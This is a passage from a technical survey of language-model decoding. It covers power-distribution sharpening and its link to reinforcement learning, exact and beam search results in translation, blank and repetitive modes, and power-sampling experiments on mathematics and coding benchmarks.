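The entropy in the formula measures the model's own uncertainty about its text. A repetitive passage or a confidently stated falsehood can have a very predictable suffix.

The order α also affects which continuations count as predictable. Suppose two openings are equally probable. After the first, one continuation has probability 0.50 and fifty others have 0.01 each. After the second, two continuations have 0.45 each and a third has 0.10. At α = 2, the sums of squares are 0.255 and 0.415, so the power distribution favours the second opening, although its best continuation is less probable. At α = 7 it favours the first, because higher powers give more weight to the most probable continuation.

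Taking the logarithm of a token's weight under the power distribution and dividing by α gives log p(a) plus a term for the suffix. For "The", the suffix term is 0 at α = 1, −0.546 at α = 2 and −0.814 at α = 4. As α → ∞, it approaches −1.003, which is the value function at "The", the log-probability of the best completion after that prefix. The exponent thus controls how much the future counts, as the discount factor did in the earlier decision problem.

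Differences in predictability add up over a long text. Suppose two equally probable openings are each followed by 100 independent tokens, with an entropy of 1.0 per token after the first opening and 0.9 after the second. The total gap is 10, so at α = 2 the power distribution favours the second opening by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Sharpening jointly over the opening and only the next ten tokens would reduce the factor to e, or about 2.7. Token-level temperature would treat the openings equally. Tokens in real text depend on one another, but small differences in uncertainty can still accumulate until they outweigh the probability of the next token.

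Once a text ends, no uncertainty remains about how it continues, so whole-sequence sharpening can also favour stopping early, which helps "Thanks" in the example. Tomihari and Sato's theory assumes texts of a fixed length, and their experiments average the log-probability over the number of tokens to remove the effect of length. In practice, sharpening doesn't always shorten the output. Karan and Du's approximate sampler produced answers to mathematics problems that averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the unsharpened model.

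Exact sharpening over whole texts takes too much computation for real models because it requires a sum over every possible suffix. Ji and colleagues show that this sum equals an average of q_a(z)^(α − 1) over suffixes drawn from the base model, so a decoder can estimate it by sampling continuations. Tomihari and Sato prove that no rule based on next-token probabilities alone can reproduce the power distribution in general.

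### The power distribution as the result of reinforcement learning

The power distribution is also the exact solution of a reinforcement learning problem. As before, the solution multiplies each text's old probability by exp(reward / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model. If the reward is the self-reward, meaning the base model's own log-probability of the text, the multiplier is

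exp(log P(text) / β) = P(text)^(1/β)

Multiplying by the old probability P(text) gives P(text)^(1 + 1/β), which after rescaling is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. A penalty strength of β = 1 gives α = 2, and β = 1/3 gives α = 4, the exponent Karan and Du use in most of their experiments. Without the penalty, the best policy would always write the most probable text.

The penalty is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the texts the new system writes. The table shows both parts of the objective for the running example, with β = 1.

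| System | Average self-reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | −1.330 | 0 | −1.330 |
| Token-level temperature, α = 2 | −1.389 | 0.021 | −1.410 |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | −1.210 | 0.060 | −1.270 |
| Always the mode, "Thanks" | −0.916 | 0.916 | −1.833 |
| Greedy decoding, "The cat" | −1.514 | 1.514 | −3.028 |

The power distribution has the highest total, as the theory requires. Token-level temperature does worse than plain sampling even on self-reward alone, because it moves probability from "Thanks" to the less probable replies that begin with "The". This need not happen with real models; in Tomihari and Sato's main experiment, token-level temperature raised the average self-reward per token.

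Repeating the procedure sharpens the distribution further. If the trained model becomes the new base model and supplies the new reward, a second round with β = 1 squares the probabilities again and gives α = 4. Further rounds increasingly concentrate the distribution on its mode.

Tomihari and Sato also use the equivalence to train a model without reinforcement learning. They draw texts from an approximation of the power distribution and train a copy of the model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. In the example, 57% of the training replies would be "Thanks", and a copy that fitted them perfectly would give that opening a probability of 0.57. Plain sampling from the copy would then reproduce the power distribution, although the decoder and the loss both work one token at a time. The preference for predictable continuations comes from the training texts, which were produced by a procedure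 that scored whole sequences. This is an example of janus's point that training on AI-generated text can stop being blind to consequences.

### What kind of objective this is

A base model combined with an exact whole-sequence sharpener writes each text with the same probability as a system perfectly optimized for self-reward, subject to the penalty. We can therefore predict the combined system's choices correctly by treating it as pursuing that objective, including its choice of "Thanks" over a more probable first token. In this limited, behavioural sense, it accepts a less probable token now to make later ones easier to predict. It does this even when its underlying model was trained only to predict, although some alignment researchers argue that predictors never act to make later predictions easier.

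Showing that a system is optimal for some reward is easy, however. Take any distribution that gives positive probability to the same texts as the base model, and define the reward of each text as β × log(new probability / old probability). The reinforcement learning formula then returns exactly that distribution. Plain sampling is optimal for a constant reward, and token-level temperature is optimal for this one, with β = 1 / (α − 1):

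reward = log P(text) + (sum of the Rényi entropies of the next-token distributions along the text)

At α = 2, the first step of the example has an entropy of 0.654. "Thanks" scores −0.916 + 0.654 = −0.262, and "The cat" scores −1.514 + 0.654 + 1.092 = 0.232. The added entropies compensate for the uncertainty at each position, so an opening that leads to uncertainty is not penalised for it. Self-reward has no such compensation. Both kinds of sharpening therefore have objectives that cover whole texts, but only whole-sequence sharpening penalises future uncertainty. The case for attributing an objective to the whole-sequence sharpener is stronger mainly because its reward is simple and can be stated without reference to the decoder.

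The equivalence also concerns only the probabilities of outputs, and many mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. The program that draws pairs of replies and keeps the matching ones samples exactly from the power distribution at α = 2, without estimating the future or representing a goal. The network inside it does the same computation as in plain sampling. Zhou and colleagues describe the power distribution as having an implicit bias toward "planning ahead", which fairly describes the tokens it favours but is not evidence that the network plans.

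The reward also isn't checked against anything outside the text. A high-probability text is typical of the training data, but as Aboulalaâ stresses, that doesn't make it correct. Tomihari and Sato prove that as α increases, the average of any other quality of the text changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that quality and self-reward under the current power distribution. Sharpening therefore improves correctness only if the model's more probable answers tend to be more correct.

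In the running example, suppose a user wants replies that mention an animal. Plain sampling produces one 60% of the time. The covariance between mentioning an animal and self-reward is −0.166, so raising α from 1 to 1.1 lowers the share to about 58%. At α = 2, the share is 43%. Tomihari and Sato tested the extreme case with a network whose weights were still random. Sharpening raised its average self-reward per token from −13.4 to −12.4, but the network still answered every mathematics problem incorrectly.

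## Translation and text-generation experiments with wide and exact search

Sharpening moves a decoder's output towards the model's most probable texts, so it helps only if those texts are also good. Researchers in machine translation tested this first, because their models were small enough to search exactly. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and are now dated, because the networks are far smaller than current chat models and most do a single task. There are fewer tests on instruction-tuned models from 2025 and 2026, and they compare decoders without finding the most probable text.

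A decoder that searches for the mode can produce a bad text because it misses the mode, which is a search error, or because the model gives a bad text a higher probability than a good one, which is a model error. Researchers could not count search errors in unrestricted translation until they had a way to find the mode.

### Exact search

Finding the mode is infeasible in the worst case, but a search can save much of the work by abandoning any prefix that is already less probable than a finished text. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search on this fact:

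1. Run ordinary beam search and record the log-probability of its translation. This is the bound that a better translation has to beat.
2. Start from the empty text and go through the possible next tokens, trying the end marker first.
3. Add the token's log-probability to the score so far. If the total is below the bound, abandon this branch and everything that could follow it.
4. Otherwise, append the token and repeat from step 2, following each branch to its end before trying the next one. This order is called depth-first search.
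5. If a branch reaches the end marker with a score above the bound, save that text and raise the bound to its score.
6. When no branches remain, the saved text is the mode. If the search never saved one, the mode is the beam's translation.

In the running example, suppose the search starts from the greedy reply, "The cat", so the bound is 0.22. It follows "The" at 0.60, but "The dog" at 0.20 and "The fox" at 0.18 fall below the bound. It then tries "Thanks" at 0.40, reaches the end marker, and raises the bound to 0.40. No branches remain, so "Thanks" is the mode. With 32,000 possible tokens at each step, as in Stahlberg and Byrne's model, step 3 accounts for most of the reduction in computation. Trying the end marker first often raises the bound early, which lets the search abandon more branches.

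### The empty translation

Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on all 2,169 sentences of the English-German test set from WMT15, the 2015 edition of an annual translation competition. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Decoder | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
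|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half the sentences, the mode (the model's most probable output) was an empty translation, consisting only of the end marker. Greedy decoding and beam search produced usable translations of those sentences only because they missed the mode. A beam of width 100 was ten times slower than one of width 10 and still missed the mode for 53.62% of sentences. BLEU fell as the beam widened because the translations became too short.

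The table also shows that beam search finds non-blank modes more reliably than its 57.7% miss rate suggests. The beam of width 10 never returned a blank, so it missed the mode in the 51.8% of sentences whose mode was blank. It also missed the mode in another 5.9% of sentences, or about one in eight of those whose mode contained any words.

A blank translation can be the most probable output because it contains only one improbable token, the end marker. Suppose each token of a good translation has a probability of 0.7. A 20-token translation then has a probability of about 1 in 1,250, and a 40-token one about 1 in 1.6 million. If the model gives the end marker a probability of 1 in 1,000 at the first position, the blank is more probable than either. In Stahlberg and Byrne's data, the most probable output was blank for almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens.

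Other networks had the same problem. The most probable output was blank for 47.7% of sentences with a recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional one and 25.8% with a larger and better Transformer, the design that most current language models use.

Stahlberg and Byrne then tested whether length was the only problem. They first required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. This ruled out empty translations, but many outputs were between 0.3 and 0.5 times the source length, so they concluded that the model has a general bias towards short texts. When they instead fixed the length to that of the beam's translation, exact search scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as the beam. Fixing it to the length of the human translation gave 37.9. Dividing the log-probability by length, the common correction, gave translations of about the right length but scored 36.4, slightly below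 the uncorrected beam.

These length tests cover only part of the test set because restricted searches are slower, and the researchers stopped any that took more than a day on one sentence. The sentences in the fixed-length tests were probably easier, since beam search scored 37.0 on them and 30.3 on the full set. On these sentences, once the length was right, maximizing whole-sequence probability neither hurt translation quality nor improved on beam search.

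### Wider beams and early sacrifices

Widening the beam in steps shows where output quality starts to fall. Cohen and Beck (2019) did this for translation, summarization and image captioning in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*. They scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human summary, and translations and captions with BLEU.

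| Task | B = 1 | B = 3 | B = 5 | B = 25 | B = 100 | B = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English-German | 25.27 | 26.00 | 26.11 | 25.11 | 23.09 | 21.38 |
| Translation, English-French | 40.15 | 40.77 | 40.83 | 40.52 | 38.64 | 35.03 |
| Summarization | 33.56 | 34.22 | 34.16 | 34.01 | 33.67 | 33.23 |
| Image captioning | 29.66 | 32.36 | 31.96 | 30.04 | 29.87 | 29.79 |

Scores on every task peaked at a beam width of 3 or 5 and then fell, although wider beams found more probable texts. At a width of 250, scores on both translation tasks and summarization were lower than with greedy decoding. The decline was steep in translation and slight in summarization.

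To find the cause, Cohen and Beck looked at each place where the chosen text departed from the most probable next token. They call each such departure a search discrepancy, and its gap is the difference in log-probability between the most probable token and the chosen one. In their French example, the candidates after "comment" are "vas" (log-probability −0.69), "est" (−0.92) and "venu" (−2.99). Choosing "est" gives a gap of 0.23, and choosing "venu" gives a gap of 2.30.

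Beam search with a width of 5 began 386 of the English-German translations with a token other than the most probable one. Of these, 200 scored better than the greedy translation, 169 scored worse and the rest scored the same. Wider beams produced more of these early departures from the most probable token, with larger probability gaps, and most of the additional ones led to worse translations. The typical bad output started with a very improbable token and continued with highly probable ones.

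Beam search can accept a less probable token now to reach a more probable sequence later, which greedy decoding can never do. The blank translation is the extreme case, since it consists of one very improbable end-of-sequence token and no later tokens lower its probability. A wider beam can accept even less probable tokens because it keeps prefixes that are further behind the most probable one.

Cohen and Beck also tested this explanation by preventing beam search from choosing any token whose gap exceeded a fixed limit or, in a second version, whose rank among the candidates was too low. They tuned the limits on separate data. Either rule eliminated the decline at large widths, so the decline depends on choosing tokens much less probable than the best one, not on the width itself. The experiment doesn't explain why such choices usually lead to bad text.

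Beam widths are only roughly comparable across studies, because results also depend on when the search stops. Stahlberg and Byrne's beam search stops when its best candidate is finished. According to *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022), two widely used software libraries instead stop as soon as B candidates have finished and return the best of these.

### Why narrow beams help

Narrow beams give better text than an exact search for the mode, so their search errors must be useful ones. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, asked which objective such a beam maximizes exactly. For greedy decoding, their answer is

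score = log P(text) − λ × (sum of the squared gaps along the text)

Cohen and Beck measured the same gap. When the penalty weight λ is 0, the best-scoring text is the mode. Meister and colleagues prove that as λ grows without limit, the best-scoring text becomes the greedy text. A similar penalty on sets of B texts gives beam search.

In the running example, "The cat" has no gaps, so it scores −1.514 for any λ. "Thanks" has one gap of 0.405, the difference between log 0.60 and log 0.40, and scores −0.916 − 0.164λ. "The cat" scores higher once λ exceeds about 3.6.

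Because the penalty squares each gap, one large gap is penalized much more than several small ones with the same total. Suppose the end marker has a probability of 0.001 at the first step and the best token has 0.5. A blank translation then has a gap of 6.2 and a penalty of 38.6λ. Ten gaps of 0.62 add up to the same loss in log-probability, but their penalty is only 3.9λ. Even a small λ therefore rules out blank translations while allowing small departures from the greedy choice.

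Meister and colleagues connect this penalty to a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly across a sentence. For example, the optional "that" in "the family that you cook for" marks the start of the clause before "you" begins its content. In text from a language model, information is spread evenly when surprisal, the negative log-probability of each token, varies little.

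In translation experiments, BLEU was higher when surprisal varied less. Exact search on a penalized score performed about as well as beam search on the raw score, and the penalties reduced the decline in BLEU at large beam widths. These results show that avoiding large sacrifices is enough to explain the success of narrow beams. They are weaker evidence for the cognitive hypothesis, because changing λ also removes blank and truncated translations, which would raise BLEU regardless of what readers prefer.

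### A task where greedy decoding finds the mode

The most probable text is sometimes good. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) studied models that produce a grammatical form of a word, one character at a time. For the German word "Bruder" (brother) and the instruction "genitive plural", the correct output is "Brüder". The study used data from 90 languages and two kinds of model, a Transformer and a neural version of the older hidden Markov model.

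The experiments used Dijkstra's algorithm to find the mode, the most probable complete text. The algorithm repeatedly selects the most probable text found so far and extends it if it is unfinished. The first finished text it selects is the mode, because extending the others cannot make them more probable.

| Measure | Transformer | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding missed the mode | 0.68% | 6.20% |
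| Beam of width 10 missed the mode | 0% | 2.33% |
| Mode was the empty string | 0% | 2.03% |
| Accuracy, greedy decoding | 90.34% | 86.03% |
| Accuracy, exact search | 90.37% | 85.60% |

When Forster and colleagues ran a Transformer on German-English translation, greedy decoding missed the model's most probable output for 63.1% of sentences. In inflection, maximizing the probability of the whole sequence barely changed accuracy.

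The Transformer gave the mode an average log-probability of −0.617, or a probability of 0.54, compared with about 0.001 for the empty string. Greedy decoding always finds a mode with a probability above one half. The probability varied between words, but the average helps explain why greedy decoding so rarely missed the mode.

Forster and colleagues offer two possible reasons why translation is different. One is that an inflection task nearly always has a single correct answer, while a sentence has many good translations that share the probability between them. The other is that translation models may have too little training data for such a difficult task. The hidden Markov model's results give some support to the second reason. Its mode was the empty string for 8.65% of test words in languages with under 1,000 training examples, 0.0002% in languages with at least 10,000, and 81.25% in Zarma,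 which had 56. Forster and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which reason is correct.

*Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021) reports that wide beams harm speech recognition as well as translation. The first reason is harder to apply to speech recognition, because a recording usually has one correct transcript. The paper examines the lengths of the training sentences as a source of bias in both tasks.

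### Model error or an unrepresentative mode

The first general explanation is that the models are wrong. A translation model should give a blank almost no probability, and one that gives it too much has a length bias. If model error were the only cause, the problem would shrink as models improved, and to some extent it does. A blank was the most probable output half as often in Stahlberg and Byrne's larger Transformer as in their smaller one, and more training data had a similar effect in inflection. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott et al., 2018) identified another model error: translation models spread too much probability across possible sentences, so they often underestimate individual good translations.

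The second explanation doesn't require model error or search error. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences. A typical run therefore has about 60 heads, and roughly 97% of runs have between 50 and 70. Greedy decoding and beam search on a perfect model of the coin would both return 100 heads, which is unlike a typical run.

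Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show how this can make the mode of a language model bad as well as unusual. Suppose that in a small fraction ε of the training examples, the correct output is replaced by one of ten bad outputs chosen at random. Blanks and copies of the input are realistic examples. If the task is to translate a simple sentence with 20 equally good translations, the mode of a perfectly trained model is a good translation as long as ε is below one third. If the task is to write an abstract for a scientific paper, with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, ε has to be below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. So if one abstract in a trillion is bad, the perfectly trained model's mode is bad, although sampling from the model would produce a bad output only about once in a trillion tries.

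Ott and colleagues had already found such contamination in real translation data, where the target sentence was sometimes a copy of the source. They attribute much of the decline at large beam widths to these copies. Dividing by length doesn't help, because a copy is about as long as a translation. If a model copies its input with a probability of one in a billion, and the tokens of a correct translation have an average probability of 0.5, the copy becomes more probable than the translation once the sentence is longer than about 30 tokens.

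If noise and many valid answers cause blank modes, these should be most common for open-ended requests, even when the model gives a blank output very little probability. Yoshida and colleagues tested this with a version of the exact search that could handle models with seven billion parameters.

| Model | Inputs with a blank mode |
|---|---|
| Chinese-English translation model | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 (345 million parameters), trained further on short stories | 28.7% |
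| LLaMA-7B, a base model | 70.7% |
| Alpaca, LLaMA trained on instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco, LLaMA trained on instructions | 7.7% |

In translation, longer source sentences had blank modes more often. The probability of a blank fell with length, but too slowly to offset the growing number of good translations. The prompts where LLaMA's mode was not blank were mostly factual questions with a single answer, while those where Alpaca and Guanaco had blank modes were generally more open-ended. In *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida (2023) checked the link between blank modes and many possible answers more directly by drawing five sample replies to each of 1,000 prompts. The blank modes of Alpaca and Guanaco tended to occur only where the samples had low log-probabilities, which is a sign of many possible answers.

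These results fit the second explanation well, but they don't rule out model error. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't match their training distribution perfectly, and the argument about noise shows only that a blank mode doesn't prove that the model is bad. The LLaMA-7B figure also needs care because the model wasn't trained to follow instructions, so a blank after an instruction may be a reasonable prediction of how such a document ends. The lower figures for Alpaca and Guanaco, whose training data always contained full replies, are more relevant to chat systems.

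Other kinds of noise harm sampling instead. Yoshida and colleagues describe a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. Samples from a perfect model contain ten mistakes on average, and about one in 38,000 contains none (the paper's figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ seems to be an error). The mode contains no mistakes, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than a misspelling. Top-k and top-p sampling reduce these mistakes by removing the least probable tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p.

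### Repetition

A long text can also have a high probability if it repeats itself. In the best-known demonstration, Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI, produced degenerate text under beam search, typically by repeating the same phrase. They proposed top-p sampling as a remedy.

A passage that has already appeared twice is easy to predict a third time. Suppose each token of a repeated passage has a probability of 0.95, and each token of a new passage has 0.4. Fifty repeated tokens then have a probability of about 0.08, compared with about 10⁻²⁰ for any particular new passage of the same length. A decoder that maximizes the probability of the whole text will therefore take a fairly improbable step to enter such a loop. Greedy decoding doesn't look ahead, so it enters a loop only by accident, but it then stays there because the most probable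 next token continues the repetition.

This is an extreme form of the preference for predictable continuations, and searching for a more probable text will not correct it. Wang and colleagues describe diverse beam search, which divides the beam into groups and pushes each group to differ from the others, so it no longer ranks candidates by probability alone. They also note that beam search suits translation and summarization, where output length is fairly predictable, better than dialogue and stories.

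### Searches that exclude bad outputs

If a few bad texts are more probable than many good ones, a decoder could exclude the bad ones and take the most probable of the rest. Yoshida and colleagues call this attribute-conditional search, which looks for the most probable text among those with a chosen property, such as a certain length. In the running example, the most probable reply overall is "Thanks", but the most probable reply that mentions an animal is "The cat".

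They first searched exactly for the most probable output of a fixed length. They stopped at 12 tokens because long texts have low probabilities, so the search can abandon fewer branches and needs more computation. The translation and story models nearly always produced fluent, relevant text when the length allowed a complete sentence. This seems to conflict with Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that outputs are still too short when empty outputs are excluded. However, Stahlberg and Byrne's search set only a minimum length, so short texts kept an advantage over long ones that a fixed length removes.

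Conditioning on length was not enough for the LLaMA models, whose modes were bad in other ways. LLaMA's mode often repeated the prompt, Guanaco's was often part of the prompt, and Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of 1,000 prompts. Exact search under more complicated conditions took too much computation, so Yoshida and colleagues used a beam search guided by a classifier, a small model that estimates whether a text will have the desired property. For LLaMA-7B, Yoshida's thesis describes combining two classifiers, one for whether the reply is complete and one for whether it is irrelevant.

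When the condition was length, this search found more probable outputs than ordinary beam search did, and those outputs scored higher on automated metrics and in human ratings. It also produced reasonable replies from LLaMA-7B without any instruction training. These results support the claim that highly probable text can also be good, but only after a person has specified which failures to exclude. The search maximizes the probability of the whole text subject to those conditions, so the quality of its output depends on the list of conditions being complete.

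### Instruction-tuned models

With newer models, beam search still finds more probable text than greedy decoding. In *Reflection-Window Decoding*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities of texts that the two methods generated from prompts in MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions. The two texts for each prompt had the same number of tokens, so a bias towards short texts could not affect the comparison.

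The experimenters could not find such models' true mode, the most probable text of a given length, so they used the beam's text as a stand-in. If the beam's text is more probable than the greedy text, greedy decoding has missed the mode. If it isn't, greedy decoding may still have missed it. The greedy text was consistently less probable than the beam's, even after a few new tokens. The gap persisted when both decoders started partway through an answer, so it does not come only from the choice of opening.

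Higher probability did not bring better answers. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions from 57 subjects, the instruction-tuned model Phi-3 Medium gave these results, averaged over subjects:

| Decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 78.14% |
| Beam, width 4 | 76.44% |
| Sampling (top-k and top-p, temperature 1) | 71.97% |

Beam search scored slightly higher than greedy decoding on science and mathematics but more than three points lower on the humanities. Sampling did worst, which is unsurprising when each question has one right answer and the model gets one attempt. On MT-Bench, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare replies that Llama 3.1 8B generated with beam search and greedy decoding. GPT-4o preferred the beam search reply 46.3% of the time. Ties were possible, so the greedy replies weren't necessarily better, but the result is no evidence of an advantage for beam search.

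Tang and colleagues' method uses beam search only where the model is uncertain. It decodes greedily and measures the entropy of each next-token distribution. If the entropy stays above 0.5 for four tokens in a row, it replaces those four with the result of a short beam search and then continues. On MMLU this matched greedy decoding at 78.15%. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o preferred its replies to the greedy ones 66.67% of the time, much more often than it preferred those of full beam search. This fits the older finding that a limited search does better than a wide one, although the evidence comes from one model and one automated judge.

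*Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which beams of width 3 to 5 usually beat greedy decoding and quality fell beyond some width. It notes that this work covered few languages, mostly ones with plenty of training data. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) considers widths of 2 to 5 sufficient and says that sampling is now more common for open-ended text because it produces more diverse output.

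Diversity matters most when a system makes several attempts at a problem. Researchers often measure success in this setting with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) reports that in preliminary tests, two variants of beam search designed to produce more varied candidates had lower Pass@k than sampling, but it gives no figures for them. The paper's explanation is that searching for the most probable text works against the exploration that reasoning problems require. Sampling from a sharpened distribution over whole texts has improved results on such problems.

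## Reasoning experiments that sharpen whole sequences

Whole-sequence sharpening has made small models much better at mathematics and programming problems. This is surprising because in the translation experiments the most probable output was often blank. Karan and Du started this line of work in 2025 with an algorithm they call power sampling. Other groups have since built faster versions, and some got less favourable results when they reran the original.

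### The power sampling algorithm

Power sampling needs only the ratio between two texts' probabilities, so it avoids the sum over all possible texts that makes exact sharpening infeasible. Karan and Du tested a four-step version on reasoning problems.

1. Write the next 192 tokens by sampling with a token-level temperature of 1/α.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far. Keep everything before it and write the rest again, at the same temperature.
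3. Compute R = (P(new) / P(old))^α × Q(old) / Q(new). Here P is the model's sequence probability, and Q is the probability that step 2 would write that particular ending. If R is at least 1, accept the new text. Otherwise accept it with probability R.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1, until the text ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

This accept-or-reject rule is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. With enough repetitions, it samples texts from the power distribution, but ten repetitions per block give only an approximation.

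The formula for R simplifies because Q uses the same next-token probabilities, raised to the same power. For each text, only a product over the rewritten positions remains. Each factor is the sum of the next-token probabilities at that position, each raised to the power α. This sum is close to 1 where the model is nearly certain of the next token and close to 0 where it is very uncertain, so a new ending is more likely to replace the old one if it passes through positions where the model is more certain.

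In the running example with α = 2, the sum is 1 after "Thanks" and 0.336 after "The", and the first step's sum is the same for both. A rewrite from "The cat" to "Thanks" has R = 1 / 0.336 = 2.98, so the decoder always accepts it. The decoder accepts the reverse rewrite only 33.6% of the time. Sampling with token-level temperature alone produces "Thanks" 31% of the time. Repeated accept-or-reject steps raise this to 57%, which is the probability of "Thanks" under the power distribution.

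The long horizon therefore enters only in step 3. The decoder writes a continuation and then checks how predictable it was, rather than forecasting what will follow a token.

Each rewrite in power sampling covers half of the text so far on average, so the total number of tokens generated grows with the square of the text's length. Karan and Du calculate that the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers of 679 tokens, the average length on their mathematics problems. By the same formula, a 10,000-token answer would need about 130 times as many.

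### Results on three small models

Karan and Du tested two models with seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, with α = 4. They used four benchmarks:

- MATH500, 500 competition mathematics problems
- HumanEval, 164 programming tasks that automated tests check
- GPQA Diamond, 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions
- AlpacaEval 2.0, 805 general requests, where GPT-4-turbo judges how often the reply beats one of its own

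The experiments compared power sampling with plain sampling, with token-level temperature at the same exponent, and with copies of the models trained with reinforcement learning on other problems from the MATH collection. Each system gave one answer per problem. All scores are percentages.

| Model and benchmark | Plain sampling | Token-level temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
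|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AlpacaEval | 14.8 | 18.2 | 17.7 | 16.7 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics without any training. Its large lead on Phi-3.5-mini is weaker evidence for the method, because reinforcement learning barely improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming.

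In these tests, token-level temperature beat power sampling only in the last row, and by half a point. On the same benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling scored 8.6, plain sampling 7.1 and token-level temperature 5.3. Neither method was therefore consistently better on open-ended requests.

### How much comes from the longer horizon

Token-level temperature sharpens without looking ahead, so comparing it with power sampling separates the effect of sharpening from that of the longer horizon. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points (77%) that power sampling gained. The share is 63% for Qwen2.5-7B and 72% for Phi-3.5-mini. Most of the improvement in these tests came from sharpening, and the longer horizon added 3 to 8 points.

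This split may understate the horizon's effect, because ten rewrites per block only approximate the power distribution. With no rewrites, the algorithm is token-level temperature sampling. Karan and Du found that two rewrites per block added 3 to 4 points on the Qwen models and that increasing from two to ten added at most another 3 to 4, after which accuracy levelled off.

The split may also overstate the effect, because power sampling uses far more computation than token-level temperature. Ji and colleagues tested two simpler ways to use extra computation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Generating 32 complete answers and returning the one with the highest probability under the model gave 68.4% on MATH500, no better than token-level temperature. Generating 16 answers and returning the most common final result, which doesn't use sequence probabilities, gave 78.9%, better than both power sampling and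 reinforcement learning. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, this voting method reached only 67.0%, below power sampling's 70.6%, and it works only where answers are easy to compare.

Accuracy also doesn't keep rising with α, as it would if more probable answers were always better, so sequence probability isn't the whole explanation. Karan and Du found that accuracy was highest at α = 4 and fairly stable for any α of 2 or more. Ji and colleagues found that 4 and 5 worked best and 8 did worse. Part of the decline could come from the samplers, which have more trouble moving between different solutions when the distribution is very sharp.

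### Faster samplers

Rewriting one text repeatedly is slow because each rewrite has to wait for the previous one. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a weighted population of candidates. It writes 64 texts in parallel with token-level temperature. At each token, it multiplies each text's weight by the same sum of powered probabilities that decides step 3 of power sampling. When a few texts hold most of the weight, it copies those and discards weak ones. At the end, it draws one text at random according to the weights.

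Like beam search, this method drops weak prefixes without estimating what could follow them, but it ranks them by how certain the model was along the way, while beam search ranks them by probability. It scored 76.1% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 and took 1.46 times as long as plain sampling, compared with 18.2 times for the original algorithm. The model still processes up to 64 times as many tokens, but a GPU can process them in parallel. Without the copying and discarding, accuracy fell to 72.6%. Returning the most probable of 64 plain samples gave 71.4%.

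Ji and colleagues correct token-level temperature before choosing each token. Their decoder takes the eight most probable candidates, generates eight short continuations of each, and uses their probabilities to estimate the suffix term that token-level temperature leaves out. In practice, it works on blocks of tokens to save computation. This is the only one of these methods that looks ahead before choosing. The decoder scored 75.8% on the same test and took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for the original algorithm.

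Zhou and colleagues kept the original algorithm but changed where it cuts. In a long proof, the choice of strategy may take only a few tokens near the beginning, so a random cut usually comes later and the rewrite changes only details. Their version favours positions where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just jumped, a sign that the model faces a real choice. To check this, they rewrote solutions 16 times from positions with large jumps and from positions with small ones. On average, 63% of the final answers were distinct after large jumps and 47% after small ones.

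They also ran all the methods under the same conditions, using their own implementations of the two competing samplers. These are their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including those on AIME 2026, a hard mathematics competition.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 50.1 | 31.0 | 29.0 | 4.8 |
| Token-level temperature | 68.3 | 55.8 | 33.1 | 6.4 |
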